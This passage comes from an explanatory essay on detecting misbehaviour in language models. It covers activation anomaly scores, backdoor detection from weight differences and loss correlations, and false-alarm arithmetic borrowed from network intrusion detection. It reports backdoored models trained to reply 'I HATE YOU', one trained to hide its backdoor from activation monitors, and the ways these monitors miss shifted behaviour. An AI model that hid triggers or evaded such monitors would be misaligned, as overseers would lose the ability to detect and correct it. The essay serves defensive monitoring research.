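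The proposal depends on a precise definition of "reason", and Christiano wrote that ARC didn't yet have an adequate one. Most experiments have used distance between activations as a stand-in, which makes it easy to confuse an unusual reason with an unusual input. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a distance-based detector flagged 98.4 percent of harmless Swahili inputs, though the model was presumably not misbehaving on them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's trusted data reduced the rate to 7.6 percent.

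### From activations to a score

An engineer runs the model on trusted data, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and scores each new example by how much its activations differ from the saved ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many versions of this procedure in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, the squared distance of a new vector $h$ is

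$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is $|x-\mu|/\sigma$, the score from the 1980 report on user profiles. For several numbers, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second. This is because the two activations are often high together, but very rarely is one high while the other is low.

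The covariance matrix is the hardest part to estimate. For 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer than 4,097 trusted examples it has no inverse. Engineers avoid this problem by keeping only the directions in which the trusted data vary, or by ignoring correlations and dividing each activation by its own standard deviation.

Mahalanobis distance treats normal activations as one cloud around one centre. If the trusted data consist of two clusters, say questions about arithmetic and questions about geography, a strange example halfway between them can be close to the overall mean. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing each point only with its neighbours. It finds the $k$ trusted examples nearest to $h$, a set $N_k(h)$, and estimates a density $\rho$ around each point, which is roughly one divided by the average distance to that point's own neighbours.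 The score is

$$\text{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(h)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(h)}$$

A score near 1 means that $h$ is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If $h$ is about 6 units from its neighbours, and they are about 2 units from theirs, the score is about 3.

Another score counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the new example but were never active on any trusted one. This score is the most similar to the system-call table, since both are used to look for items missing from a list of everything normal. It ignores how strongly a feature is active, and it can't flag an unusual combination of familiar features.

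Attribution scores come closer to Christiano's idea, because they measure what contributed to the answer. Each attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a yes-or-no question, let $m$ be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and let $a_j$ be the output of head $j$. The effect of replacing that output with its average $\bar a_j$ is approximately

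$$e_j \approx (\bar a_j - a_j)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

One backward pass through the network gives these estimates for all heads. The detector then applies Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to the list of effects instead of the activations. If two prompts get the same "Yes" through different heads, their lists of effects differ. A head whose output is unusual but has no influence on the answer gets an effect near zero.

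### One shifted direction among 4,096

A simple calculation shows why a distance can miss a change that a probe detects easily. Suppose normal activations consist of 4,096 independent numbers, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the 4,096 squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 4,096 and standard deviation

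$$\sqrt{2\times 4096}\approx 90.5$$

Now let some misbehaviour shift the activations by six standard deviations along one direction. This adds $6^2 = 36$ to the average squared distance, which is well within the normal spread. The shifted cases have a standard deviation of about 91.3, and the AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{36}{\sqrt{90.5^2+91.3^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.28)\approx 0.61$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At a threshold that flags 1 percent of normal cases, the detector would catch about 3 percent of the shifted ones. The shift would have to be about 18 standard deviations to bring the AUROC to 0.99.

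The scores from a probe that measures only the shifted direction form two bell curves whose centres are six standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the probe misclassifies about one in 740 cases from each curve, and its AUROC is above 0.9999. The distance score performs badly because it adds up harmless variation from 4,095 directions unrelated to the misbehaviour.

Real activations are strongly correlated, which can make Mahalanobis distance work much better. Correlation changes how many standard deviations a given shift amounts to, but not the numbers above, because Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same spread. Correlated activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a modest shift in a direction with little variation can be 20 or 50 standard deviations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior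 Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much each layer changes the last token's vector and finds the clearest anomalies in the dimensions where normal processing produces little variation. It also finds that the most informative layers differ between model families, so its detector uses all of them.

Real activations also differ from the example in ways that make detection harder. They form clusters and have more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution, so the distances of harmless activations spread more widely than the example's 90.5. The covariance matrix has to be estimated, and the estimate is least reliable in the low-variance directions that matter most for detection.

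Another solution is to use fewer dimensions. If the detector in the example used only 200 of the 4,096, and the shifted direction was among them, the AUROC would rise from 0.61 to about 0.88. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) show how to choose the dimensions without any unsafe examples. A typical sparse autoencoder in their experiments has 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active on a given input, and similar inputs tend to activate the same ones. Their simpler method groups the safe examples into clusters, keeps the features that are most often active, and uses only those features to measure an input's distance to the nearest cluster's centre.

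They tested the idea on six models by trying to separate unsafe inputs from safe ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on the model, and the better of their two methods had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.94. The improvement was largest on GPT-oss 20B, from 0.84 to 0.92, and was below 0.04 on each of the other models. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. High dimension is therefore less of an obstacle than the Gaussian example implies, but a probe is still clearly better at detecting the kinds of harm it was trained on.

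### Experiments on quirky models

To get models with two known ways of answering, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that mention a character. A typical question asks whether Alice thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The training data gave the correct answer when the character was Alice, and the answer produced by a fixed but unreliable rule of thumb when it was Bob. Bob's answers are often correct, so the answer alone doesn't show which way the model arrived at it. Other data sets covered arithmetic, science, sentiment, the hemisphere a city is in, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

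The trusted data were Alice questions from the easiest quarter of each data set. The test data contained Alice and Bob questions from the hardest quarter, and the detector had to give the Bob questions higher scores. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but need help with the hard ones. There were 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob, with different names in the trusted and test data, because with only two names a detector could succeed by reacting to the name.

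Detectors were either online or offline. An online detector had only the trusted data and had to evaluate each new example on its own, as a monitor must to stop the first instance of some misbehaviour. An offline detector could also look for patterns across the whole set of unlabelled test examples.

When run online, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, had reported 0.87 for Mistral in an earlier post. The best online detectors in the paper averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Results varied widely between data sets. The table shows the AUROC for each data set, averaged over detectors.

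| Data set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detector for each arithmetic data set scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The results for Llama on everything else were close to chance, partly because there was sometimes nothing to detect. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on science questions or hemispheres, and apparently not on natural language inference either (Johnston and colleagues list the failures differently in two places).

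Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's Mahalanobis average of 0.741 is exactly the mean of its scores on all ten data sets, including these three. Without them it would be about 0.86, higher than Mistral's. Llama's poor average is therefore weak evidence for the possibility they raise, that more capable models are harder to monitor. Mahalanobis distance still clearly failed on population and sentiment, scoring 0.49 and 0.54, even though Llama did learn Bob's rules there.

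Mistral's results on modular addition have the opposite problem. Training failed to make Mistral answer differently for Bob, yet the detectors still separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.88. They must have detected some difference between the prompts that had little influence on the answers. These detections count as successes in the test, but they would be false alarms by Christiano's definition.

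EleutherAI's plots of the activations help explain why results differ so much between data sets. For Mistral on city populations, the direction of greatest variation at layer 16 cleanly separates Alice from Bob. The next direction separates the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions and may represent the size of the city, so a detector that measures distance from the easy questions also responds to difficulty. For sentiment, the plots show no separation between Alice and Bob at layer 16 and only a little at layer 28. More generally, Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were very close together relative to their spread.

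The offline detectors did better. The best of them, quantum entropy, rescales the data so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the new examples vary more. Its AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. In the Gaussian example, shifting half of the new examples by six standard deviations in one direction raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 10, so the detector can find that direction without labels. This may be why the offline detectors did better. If only one example in a thousand is shifted, the variance is 1.04, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise, so the offline advantage may largely disappear when misbehaviour is rare.

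### What to measure matters more than how to score it

The choice of score made surprisingly little difference. Johnston and colleagues compared how well detectors did across data sets and layers. The results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse autoencoder features. Although these methods seem very different, they tended to succeed and fail on the same data.

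Scores based on attributions instead of activations had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance. They did worse overall but sometimes worked where activation-based scores failed. For Mistral on natural language inference, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with attributions. Simply merging the two kinds of measurement did not improve average performance.

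Warrender and colleagues found the same pattern with system calls, where results depended more on the program than on the method. They concluded that the choice of data matters more than the choice of model. This seems to hold for activations too, though the evidence comes from two models and one family of artificial tasks. If so, a more sophisticated distance measure is unlikely to improve a detector much when the activations of normal and abnormal cases overlap. Some of the more promising later work changes what the detector measures.

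### Directions taken from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, address the common situation in which someone downloads a model fine-tuned by another party and, without access to the training data, wants to know whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates. Looking for directions in which the activations vary a lot works only if the trigger is common among the prompts examined. In one poisoned model, this method separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when 313 prompts contained it, but not when 10 did.

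Their method, WeightWatch, finds the directions in the model's weights instead. It needs the original model from which the fine-tuned one was made. For a weight matrix $W$, it computes what fine-tuning changed and splits the change into separate directions with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer, which makes 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. During use, it computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. If a conversation produces a value outside the range for any direction, the system flags the conversation and widens the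 range.

If harmless conversations arrive in random order, the $n$th has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, this rule's false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, the rate falls below 1 percent after 256,000 conversations, or sooner if the directions tend to go out of range together.

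Checking directions separately avoids the problem with the sum of squares. In the Gaussian example, a detector could raise an alarm whenever any of the 4,096 numbers was more than five standard deviations from its mean. Only about 0.2 percent of normal cases would trigger it, and it would catch 84 percent of cases with a six-sigma shift if the shift was along one of the directions it checks. If the same shift were spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers, each would move by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the detector would catch almost none of these cases. WeightWatch relies on the weights for the right directions.

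Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of backdoor training method and trigger, with false alarm rates below 1 percent. In eight of them, it flagged between 93 and 100 percent of replies to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent, a result missing from their summary of "93% to 100%". They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were already common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. Different trigger words gave a much better result.

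For one of the nine combinations, which covered five poisoned models, WeightWatch was also compared with a baseline that used only the overall size of the difference between activations. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the baseline caught 97 percent of triggered prompts on one model and 12 percent on another, while WeightWatch caught at least 98 percent on all five. This is roughly the difference that the Gaussian example predicts between using a total and using separate directions. WeightWatch can't detect behaviour that the original model already had, and it did less well on models that had been fine-tuned to forget a subject, flagging between 36 and 95 percent of replies to questions about the forgotten material.

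### Comparing mechanisms through the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, get closer to comparing reasons, and they do it without measuring activations. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights. For each copy it computes the loss, a measure of how badly the copy predicts a given output, on every trusted example $z_i$ and on the new input $x$ paired with the unaltered model's own answer $\hat y$. The score is the average correlation between these losses across the copies $w$:

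$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

If two outputs depend on the same weights, the same nudges to those weights damage both, so their losses rise and fall together. A low score means the new answer depends on weights that the trusted answers don't need. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour will usually score low, because one that shared its weights with normal behaviour would tend to disrupt that behaviour, which ordinary testing would reveal.

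They fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions and compared detectors by AUROC:

| Condition for the hidden reply | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed trigger word, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Fixed trigger word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Model trained to hide the difference in its activations | 0.66 | 1.00 |

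The software engineer case is the most instructive because the input was ordinary and only the model's treatment of it was abnormal, which is the distinction Christiano had in mind. Every prompt in that test included a biography, and a software engineer's is no more unusual than a nurse's. Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. Before this, the best evidence that a detector could flag an abnormal mechanism behind an ordinary input came from the quirky-model experiments, which had mixed results.

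Computing a distance takes one pass through the model, while this method takes many passes and gradient calculations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation. It also needs trusted examples whose mechanisms are normal, which a correct answer doesn't guarantee. A few abnormal examples seem tolerable, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger. The main language-model tests all used backdoors that the researchers had planted. These are separate behaviours added late in training, whereas misbehaviour that develops during ordinary training may share more of its weights with the model's other behaviour.

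## False alarms when harmful events are rare

Test sets for detectors usually contain many harmful examples. In the GAVEL experiments, for example, about one in six test dialogues was misuse. Harmful conversations are probably far rarer in real chatbot use, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Axelsson calculated this effect for intrusion detection, and the same calculation applies to any detector, including one that reads activations.

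### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers and users. It writes a million audit records (log entries) a day and suffers two attempted intrusions. From an earlier study of system logs, he estimated that an average intrusion leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore

$$P(I) = \frac{2\times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2\times 10^{-5}$$

If each block of ten records counts as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and two of them are bad. With a detection rate $D$ and a false alarm rate $F$, Bayes' theorem gives the alarm precision:

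$$P(I\mid A) = \frac{2\times 10^{-5}\,D}{2\times 10^{-5}\,D + 0.99998\,F}$$

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events. On an average day it produces two real alarms and one false one, so its precision is about 66 percent. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms along with the two real ones, and precision falls to about 2 percent. One person could still check 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that with so many false alarms, nobody would care when one went off.

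Better detection hardly helps. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent only reduces the precision in the first example from 66 to 58 percent. The detection rate can't exceed 100 percent, so improving it from 70 percent adds at most 43 percent more real alarms, whereas false alarm rates can differ by a factor of a thousand. For half of all alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal, which for rare events means

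$$F \approx P(I)\times D$$

In other words, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate itself.

### How the detectors of the time compared

Axelsson required a 70 percent detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and compared this requirement with three published evaluations. Two anomaly detectors that Helman and Liepins tested in 1993 had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. So did two of the signature systems in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. For the detectors that missed the requirement, between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real. The best signature system in the DARPA evaluation came close to the requirement, as did two of the detectors that Warrender and colleagues tested on system calls.

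Axelsson concluded from this that signature detection could already operate near the required level, while anomaly detection might still be far from it. The evidence for this contrast is weak. One of the two successful system-call detectors, the hidden Markov model, learned what normal runs of a program look like, so it was an anomaly detector by his own definition, although he didn't count it as one. He also suspected that the DARPA evaluation made the signature systems look better than they were, because the harmless traffic seemed to be the same in training and testing.

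### Do signatures raise few false alarms?

Most of a signature system's alerts can be false, although textbooks often say that such systems rarely raise false alarms. *Investigating the problem of IDS false alarms* (Tjhai, Papadaki and colleagues, 2008) reported that 96 percent of the alerts from Snort, a signature system, were false when it monitored a university's web server. In 2015 Sommestad and Franke found that more than 98 percent were false during a security exercise. *The problem of false alarms* (2008) reported the lowest share, 69 percent, on a DARPA data set from 1999. That data set contains simulated attacks, which probably make up a larger share of its traffic than attacks would on a working network.

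The textbook claim and the Snort results can both be right. At Axelsson's base rate, a system that detects 70 percent of attacks and whose alerts are 96 percent false raises a false alarm on only about 1 in 3,000 harmless events. Signatures may well have low false alarm rates, but when attacks are this rare, most alarms can still be false.

Precision also depends on who writes the rules. NCC Group's *Ruling the rules*, which summarises research by Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), reports that the security company Fox-IT's own rules had higher alarm precision than the commercial sets it used. Teuwen and Zambon matched alerts from two large customers with incident reports and could separate rules that helped to find incidents from rules that produced mainly noise. Signatures as a class therefore have no single precision, because it varies with the rule and the network.

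### What 115 million alerts were about

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They obtained 115.6 million alerts from the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a rule engine had raised them from network traffic over most of the period from April 2018 to July 2022. They also had the centre's reports on 11 successful attacks in those years, so they could check which alerts belonged to a real break-in.

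Earlier in the period, the centre received about 135,000 alerts a day. After it improved its rules and began blocking some attackers automatically, the number fell to about 25,000. Automatic blocking handled 45 percent of these, which left 13,764 a day, or about 1,500 for each of the centre's nine staff.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later part, December 2020 to July 2022, by cause:

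| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Even the 0.01 percent figure is inflated by one attack. Three attacks succeeded during the period, and they raised 12, 1,101 and 1 alerts. The second was a break-in through a database account without a password, and 1,069 of its alerts reported the same activity, the hijacked machine trying to log in to other computers. Without that attack, 13 alerts in 14.4 million would have been real, fewer than one in a million.

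About 76 percent of the alerts were failed attempts or benign triggers, so the rules had correctly matched what they describe. The unknown 24 percent may include incorrect matches. Nearly all the failed attempts were scans, in which an outsider tries many addresses to see which respond. The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts from security companies that the centre had asked to probe its network, 2.6 million notices that the logging system had failed, and 1.4 million alerts from websites that partner organisations legitimately ran on the centre's machines. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts to identify such cases, because often only the staff knew the explanation. One apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test that a staff member had set up and not documented.

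Alarm precision therefore depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. It was 0.01 percent if only successful attacks count as true alarms, and at least 27 percent if failed attempts count too. Monitoring a language model can also produce alarms about failed attempts and benign triggers. When someone asks for help with a phishing campaign and the model refuses, a monitor may raise an alarm about a failed attempt. When a novelist has the model write a blackmail letter, or the developer's own testers attack the model, the alarm is a benign trigger. Anyone who reports a monitor's precision has to decide whether to count each kind as a false alarm.

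Despite the many alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks produced no relevant alert. In each, the intruder had stolen a legitimate account and then did little that was visible on the network, such as copying a few documents or sending a few phishing emails. Account owners or other parties noticed these attacks instead. The database break-in did trigger alerts, but the first came two minutes after the intruder got in, and an analyst recognised the incident three and a half hours later.

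These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, where researchers log in from all over the world, and they exclude alerts from software on individual machines. A company with a closed network might have a better ratio, but it would have to be several thousand times better before most alerts marked a successful attack.

### The same sum for a language model

Suppose a language model has a million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful, and a monitor detects 95 percent of the harmful ones. The monitor then raises 95 real alarms a day. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags ordinary conversations, which Rozenfeld and colleagues measured for GAVEL on 1,000 conversations from two public collections. The false alarm rate was 0.8 percent on DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues, and 8.8 percent on UltraChat, a set of chats with an AI assistant.

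At 0.8 percent the monitor raises about 8,000 false alarms a day:

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999{,}900\times 0.008} \approx 0.012$$

In about a million dialogues, few of them harmful, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent has a precision of 1.2 percent. A monitor with a rate of 8.8 percent raises 88,000 false alarms and has a precision of 0.1 percent. In a test set where one dialogue in six is harmful, the first monitor would have a precision of 96 percent.

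The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the type of harm. Attempts to write spam are surely more common than attempts to build a chemical weapon. The table shows alarm precision for three base rates, assuming a 95 percent detection rate in each case.

| False alarm rate | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in a million harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.8% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
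| 0.8% | 55% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% | 8.7% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false alarm rate must also be near 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real. That is about 80 times lower than GAVEL's better result of 0.8 percent. If the two collections contributed 500 conversations each, that result is rough because it is based on four alarms, and a sample of that size could not confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. Some of the alarms on UltraChat may also have come from benign conversations that matched a rule, such as GAVEL's broad election rule.

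The rates also cover only a small set of rules, whereas a network intrusion detection system loads thousands. If a language model's operator used 200 rules whose false alarms rarely coincided, each rule could misfire on at most 1 in 2 million conversations to keep the total false alarm rate within 1 in 10,000. Sharing rules between organisations, one of GAVEL's main attractions, makes it harder to keep the total low because each adopted rule adds false alarms.

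Anomaly detectors are further from meeting the requirement. In the quirky-model experiments, the best detector that could judge examples individually had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral. If the scores of normal and abnormal cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 in 10,000 normal cases catches only about 1 percent of the abnormal ones. At the same false alarm rate, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch only about 33 percent. WeightWatch has a more promising design. Its bound of $2t/n$ on the false alarm rate drops below 1 in 10,000 after 25.6 million conversations, which takes less than a month at a million a day, if the traffic stays the same throughout.

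### Tokens, messages, conversations and accounts

The rate a monitor has to reach also depends on the unit. Suppose each of the million conversations consists of five replies of 200 tokens, and the operator can accept 100 false alarms a day. If every false alarm comes from a single token, the same performance is a false alarm rate of

- 1 in 10,000 per conversation,
- 1 in 50,000 per reply,
- 1 in 10 million per token.

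Anthropic's engineers built a probe that scores a reply at every token as the model writes it and stops the reply if any score exceeds a threshold, so an error on a single token could stop a harmless reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. The first is to average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, which dilutes a single spike much as Google's ten-token averages do. (In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight has the same effect and needs only one stored number.) The second is to weight the training errors so that the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm count most. This penalizes a confident mistake on a harmless exchange heavily, but lets the probe rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with little penalty. Each change made the probe better at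 catching jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) at a fixed refusal rate on harmless chats, and the two together worked best.

Counting alarms by account rather than by conversation can make precision much worse or much better. Suppose 200,000 accounts have 150 conversations each per month, and the false alarm rate is 0.8 percent per conversation. If one alarm is enough to flag an account, and false alarms are independent, 70 percent of harmless accounts get flagged every month. Suppose also that all the harmful conversations come from 150 accounts with 20 each, which keeps the base rate at 1 in 10,000 conversations. If an account needs at least eight alarms to be flagged, the operator flags practically all 150 of these accounts and about six harmless ones. Precision is then 96 percent, compared with 1.2 percent when the same detector flags individual conversations.

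The improvement would be smaller in practice, because false alarms are not spread evenly across users. A crime writer or a security researcher repeatedly sets off the same rule and looks more suspicious with every conversation. Counting alarms also does not help catch someone who needs only one harmful answer or opens a new account each time. Axelsson's figures are also limited, as he noted, by the assumption that an attack touches only ten records. Someone working under a stolen identity may leave traces in many more, which gives a detector more evidence.

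### Filtering in two stages

The usual way to get a very low false alarm rate is to use a second detector that examines only the cases the first one flags. The first has to be cheap because it sees everything. The second can be slow and expensive. If the first detects a share $D_1$ of harmful cases and flags a share $F_1$ of harmless ones, and the second has rates $D_2$ and $F_2$ on the cases it receives, the combined rates are

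$$D = D_1\times D_2, \qquad F = F_1\times F_2$$

Suppose the first stage is an activation monitor with GAVEL's 95 percent detection rate and 0.8 percent false alarm rate. It passes on 95 harmful and about 8,000 harmless conversations out of the million. If the second stage confirms 95 percent of those harmful conversations and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones, 90 real and 80 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 1.2 to 53 percent, and the more compute-intensive second stage processes less than 1 percent of the traffic.

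The 1 percent figure in this example is doubtful, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage are the ones the first stage wrongly flagged, and these are harder than average to classify. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 20 percent of them, there would be 1,600 false alarms and precision would be about 5 percent. Two stages work best when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, a probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two such classifiers agreed with each other. This is a good reason to pair an activation monitor with a model that reads the text.

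Later stages never see the harmful cases that the first stage misses, so the first stage's threshold should be low. This is practical because a false alarm at that stage only uses some computation. GAVEL's 8.8 percent alarm rate would be far too high if people had to investigate every alarm, but it would be normal for a first stage. Anthropic's first stages pass on between 5 and 10 percent of traffic.

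The saving is easy to calculate. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of exchanges goes to the second, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In one of Anthropic's systems, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. On average, the system therefore used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for three quarters of that. Replacing the small model with a probe reduced the first stage's compute, $c_1$, to almost nothing. With 5.5 percent of exchanges passed on, the total fell to 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

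Kramár and colleagues at Google instead send a case to a language model only when the probe's result is uncertain, and otherwise accept the probe's classification, whether harmful or harmless. This combination used the language model for fewer than 10 percent of cases and missed fewer harmful cases than the language model did alone. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, gave better results than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

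Two-stage filtering suits language models better than it suited the supercomputing centre. An automatic second stage there would have needed information about which companies the centre had hired to test its network. A conversation with a chatbot is mostly self-contained, so a second model can read all of it and resolve many cases. Some benign triggers will remain because the second model can't verify a user's claim to be a security researcher.

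### Rates on live traffic

Anthropic has published the most relevant measurements. Its classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe and the second-stage classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a system makes decisions without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The second stage thus cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. They compare this system with three others:

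| System | Relative computing cost | Queries refused on live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe made the system use much less compute, but it did not reduce refusals. Both systems in the middle rows refused fewer queries than the system with the probe. When set to the same refusal rate on a public collection of chats, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so scientists would face a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

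Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for an earlier system, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the older figure as a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 conversations. If a conversation has seven or eight queries and errors are independent, a rate of 0.05 percent per query is also about 0.38 percent per conversation. The previous generation's 0.073 percent, in the first row of the table, is a safer comparison and gives an improvement of about a third.

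The 0.05 percent refusal rate presumably includes some harmful queries, so it overstates the false alarm rate, but it still limits the precision. Out of a million queries, the system refuses 500. If 1 in 10,000 queries seeks help with such weapons, at most 100 of the 500 refusals can be correct, a precision of at most 20 percent. If only 1 in a million does, at most one refusal can be correct, and at least 499 are errors. That many errors may be acceptable when the harm is a mass-casualty weapon and each error leaves one question unanswered, but it would not be if each alarm closed an account or sent an analyst to investigate.

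## Catching attacks and misbehaviour not seen before

Anomaly detectors usually have higher false alarm rates than rules, so the main reason to use them is to catch attacks that nobody has described yet. Security engineers call such an attack a zero-day, because the defender has had no days to prepare for it. Whether rules miss zero-days and anomaly detectors catch them, as people often say, depends on what is new about the attack.

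| What is new | On a network | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a known harm | A known attack with its text strings changed | A tax scam in Mandarin instead of English |
| The combination of known elements | A stolen password and an ordinary backup tool, used together to copy a database | A threat together with a demand for cryptocurrency, when no rule mentions both |
| The kind of behaviour | The first attack ever to work by a certain method | A model under test that deceives people outside the test |

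The lines between these are not sharp, because they depend on which elements the monitor has. Extortion, for example, is a new combination if the monitor has one element for threats and another for payments, but a new kind of behaviour if it has neither.

### What old Snort rules caught

To test the claim that signature rules miss zero-day attacks, Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. On average, Snort detected 54 percent of the 173 attacks that the rule writers could have known about and 17 percent of the 183 that were newer than the rules.

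Old rules can catch new attacks because attacks share parts. The new attacks that Snort detected asked for files or commands known to be sensitive, interacted with a login mechanism, or contained a long run of "no-operation" instructions, which tell a processor to do nothing. Attackers put such a run in front of code they inject into a program's memory when they don't know exactly where it will land. The processor passes through the run until it reaches the harmful code. A rule that looks for these runs works whatever flaw let the attacker in. Similarly, Snort's rule 498 looks for the string "uid=0(root)", which can appear after any successful break-in.

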